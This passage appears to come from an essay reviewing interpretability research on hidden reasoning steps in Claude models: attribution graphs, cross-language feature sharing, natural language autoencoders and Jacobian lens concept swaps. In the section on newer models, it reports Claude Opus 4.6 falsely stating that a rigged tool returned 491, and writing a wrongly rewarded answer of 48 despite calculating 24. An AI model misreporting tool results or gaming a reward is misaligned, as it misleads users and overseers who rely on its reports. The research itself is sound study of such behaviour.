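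The researchers then replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", also in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym swap required six times the features' normal activation, though in all three languages it began to work at about four times.

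To find out how general this sharing is, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version).

For example, if each version activated 100 features and the two shared 60 of them, 140 different features would be active and the overlap would be 60/140, or about 0.43. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

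The overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference between the models was especially large when Chinese was paired with English or French. Chinese doesn't share an alphabet with either language, so similar spelling can't explain the difference.

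A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. Each model also needs its own transcoder, and differences between the transcoders could explain some of the gap. The measure shows only that features are active in both languages, not that they serve the same function in each, although the antonym experiments show that they do for one task. Still, the result goes against the idea that findings from small networks exaggerate the generality of a large model's parts.

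The sharing is uneven. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness often promote the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one, as if English were the default. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar pattern in the Qwen-3 models. In their Spanish test with "el" and "la", the features for the upcoming noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

### Traces of newer models

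Anthropic has since applied attribution graphs to Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model that it released in February 2026. It built the graphs with crosscoders, following Kamath and colleagues' work on tracing attention. One graph showed the model using a result it had computed in advance, and another showed it reciting a memorised answer.

In the first case, the model had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. Testers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model falsely reported that it had returned 491. The graph contained two competing paths, one from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output and a stronger one from an "ends in 91" feature that was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. The model had therefore worked out the answer silently and later used it. Deception features became active only after the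 model had written the false report, so Anthropic concluded that it had not set out to deceive.

In the second case, which occurred during training, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle correctly as 24 but kept writing 48. Training had wrongly rewarded 48 as the answer. The graph traced the 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The system card reports no interventions on either graph, so both are less certain than the Dallas result.

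Anthropic also repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with another method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. The description of the line break after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the state from both versions, and called the difference Δ. They then replaced the model's state h at the line break with

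h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The descriptions are poor evidence by themselves because they often contain false details. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a system trained on implausible descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's states rebuilt those states almost as accurately as a normal system did, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The steering result is better evidence, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that steering might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. The evidence of planning is therefore weaker for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

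A larger test of hidden steps uses the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It finds a direction in the model's internal state for each word that the model might say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

which measures how a small change in the state at that layer affects the state at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They average over 1,000 passages to remove effects specific to one context. Multiplying the model's output weights by J_ℓ then gives one vector per word.

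To swap two concepts, they place the two words' vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate c = V⁺h, the amount of each vector in the state h. (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that is not square.) The new state is

h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ contains the same two amounts in reverse order. Everything else in the state stays the same. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. After a swap of "spider" and "ant", it answers 6.

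On 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the middle concept for a randomly chosen alternative made the intended new answer the most likely in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. With so few prompts, the gap between Haiku and the other two could be chance. The "spider" vector might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. But swapping the middle concept took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model computes the answer from the middle concept.

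These experiments cover much newer models than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but all are Anthropic's own. Outside Anthropic, most tracing uses smaller open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe an attribution graph for Llama 3.2 1B on the prompt "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Features that mark the end of a clause and the subject of a sentence help determine which reading the model follows, and altering them changes the continuation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that process images as well as text, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit from each graph.

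### Replies from the retrieval view

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the Dallas shortcut, the memorised digit table and the bias in their sample of cases. How much do these weaken their conclusion?

The Dallas swaps are compatible with the model retrieving two facts in a row, so a skeptic can accept the Texas step and still call the process retrieval. But retrieval alone does not explain how the model chooses what to recall next. In one Jacobian lens experiment, researchers applied the same swap from "France" to "China" to questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. At least for some subjects, the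 model can use one representation in several ways, depending on the question.

The order of the steps also matters. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21 rising to the top in Claude Opus 4.5, then 42, then 49. Copying internal states between runs confirmed that these values affected the answer at the depths where the lens showed them. The model may have recalled each small result from memory, but it had to use each one to reach the next. Whether to call this retrieval or a procedure is mostly a disagreement about terminology.

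A similar reply could be made about the digit table, though people who add by the school method have memorised that table too. The graph may also make the model's method look more like a table than it is. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues observe that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. If the model represents numbers on circles, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, a transcoder may break one smooth operation into many separate table entries.

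The next reply, that the hidden steps might be unnecessary because a shortcut runs beside every path, doesn't hold in every case. In the addition graph, the model needs both the estimate and the last digit to get the answer, so neither path is a shortcut for the other. In the Dallas graph, part of the apparent shortcut may come from the transcoder. But the reply is right that a model may have both a stored answer and a calculated one, and the two Opus 4.6 cases show that it can give either. In one, it gave the 491 it had calculated instead of the number in its context, and in the other it gave a memorised 48 despite calculating correctly. A correct answer therefore doesn't reveal which route produced it. Some swaps in the 50-prompt test may have failed because a direct association was strong enough to decide the answer, although a poor match between the lens and the model's own representation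 would have the same effect.

The objection about frequency is the hardest to answer. A few existence proofs can neither refute Kambhampati's claim that models mostly don't learn the algorithm nor establish Batson's claim that planning is happening all over the place.

The 50-prompt test partly answers the objection, because it measures a success rate instead of presenting a few good examples. However, the researchers chose questions with a known middle step, and the unaltered model answered nearly all of them correctly. The result suggests that hidden steps are common on questions of this kind, but it is little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

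Measuring how often production models reason in hidden steps or plan ahead would require a random sample of ordinary prompts, and far more graphs than people can label by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way to automate the labelling and grouping of features. The study covers one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping method ignores both the position of each feature and how the features influence one another. The paper also proposes a broad search for interesting graphs. This would find more examples, but to estimate a frequency, researchers would also have to count the uninteresting graphs and those they could not interpret.

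### Intermediate results, routine use and understanding

The traced cases mainly address the claim that models compute intermediate results, and they support it well. In models trained on general text, when researchers changed an unstated intermediate result, such as a U.S. state, an animal or a rhyme, the output changed to fit the new value. Discussions of these experiments often merge this claim with two others, that models compute intermediate results routinely and that they understand what they are doing.

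Lindsey and colleagues are not entirely consistent on the second claim. Their introduction states that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" internally. Their evidence better supports the more cautious statement a few paragraphs later, that they suspect similar mechanisms exist beyond their examples but cannot guarantee it.

Removing many hidden concepts at once gives a rough idea of how much a model depends on them. The Jacobian lens study did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active word vectors at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given passage was almost unaffected, and most predictions on ordinary text changed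 much less than those on two-step questions.

The method misses some intermediate results, so this does not show that models rarely need them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues text with a fixed line width, it must track the character count, yet no number appears in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, the number did appear, and the same swap changed the answer. A model can therefore compute an intermediate result without representing it in a form that this lens detects. The removal also reduced performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall that often needs only one step, so a drop in performance does not prove that a task requires a chain of steps.

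The third claim depends on what people mean by understanding. If they mean conscious experience, the experiments do not address it, and the Jacobian lens paper takes no position on it. If they mean having concepts not tied to particular words, the features shared between English and Chinese are relevant evidence. If they mean knowing how one reached an answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku did badly when it described carrying the 1, although people also often misdescribe their own methods. Understanding might also require a model to act on what it has worked out. In the triangle problem, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated 24, wrote that the answer was 24, and still put 48 in the final box.
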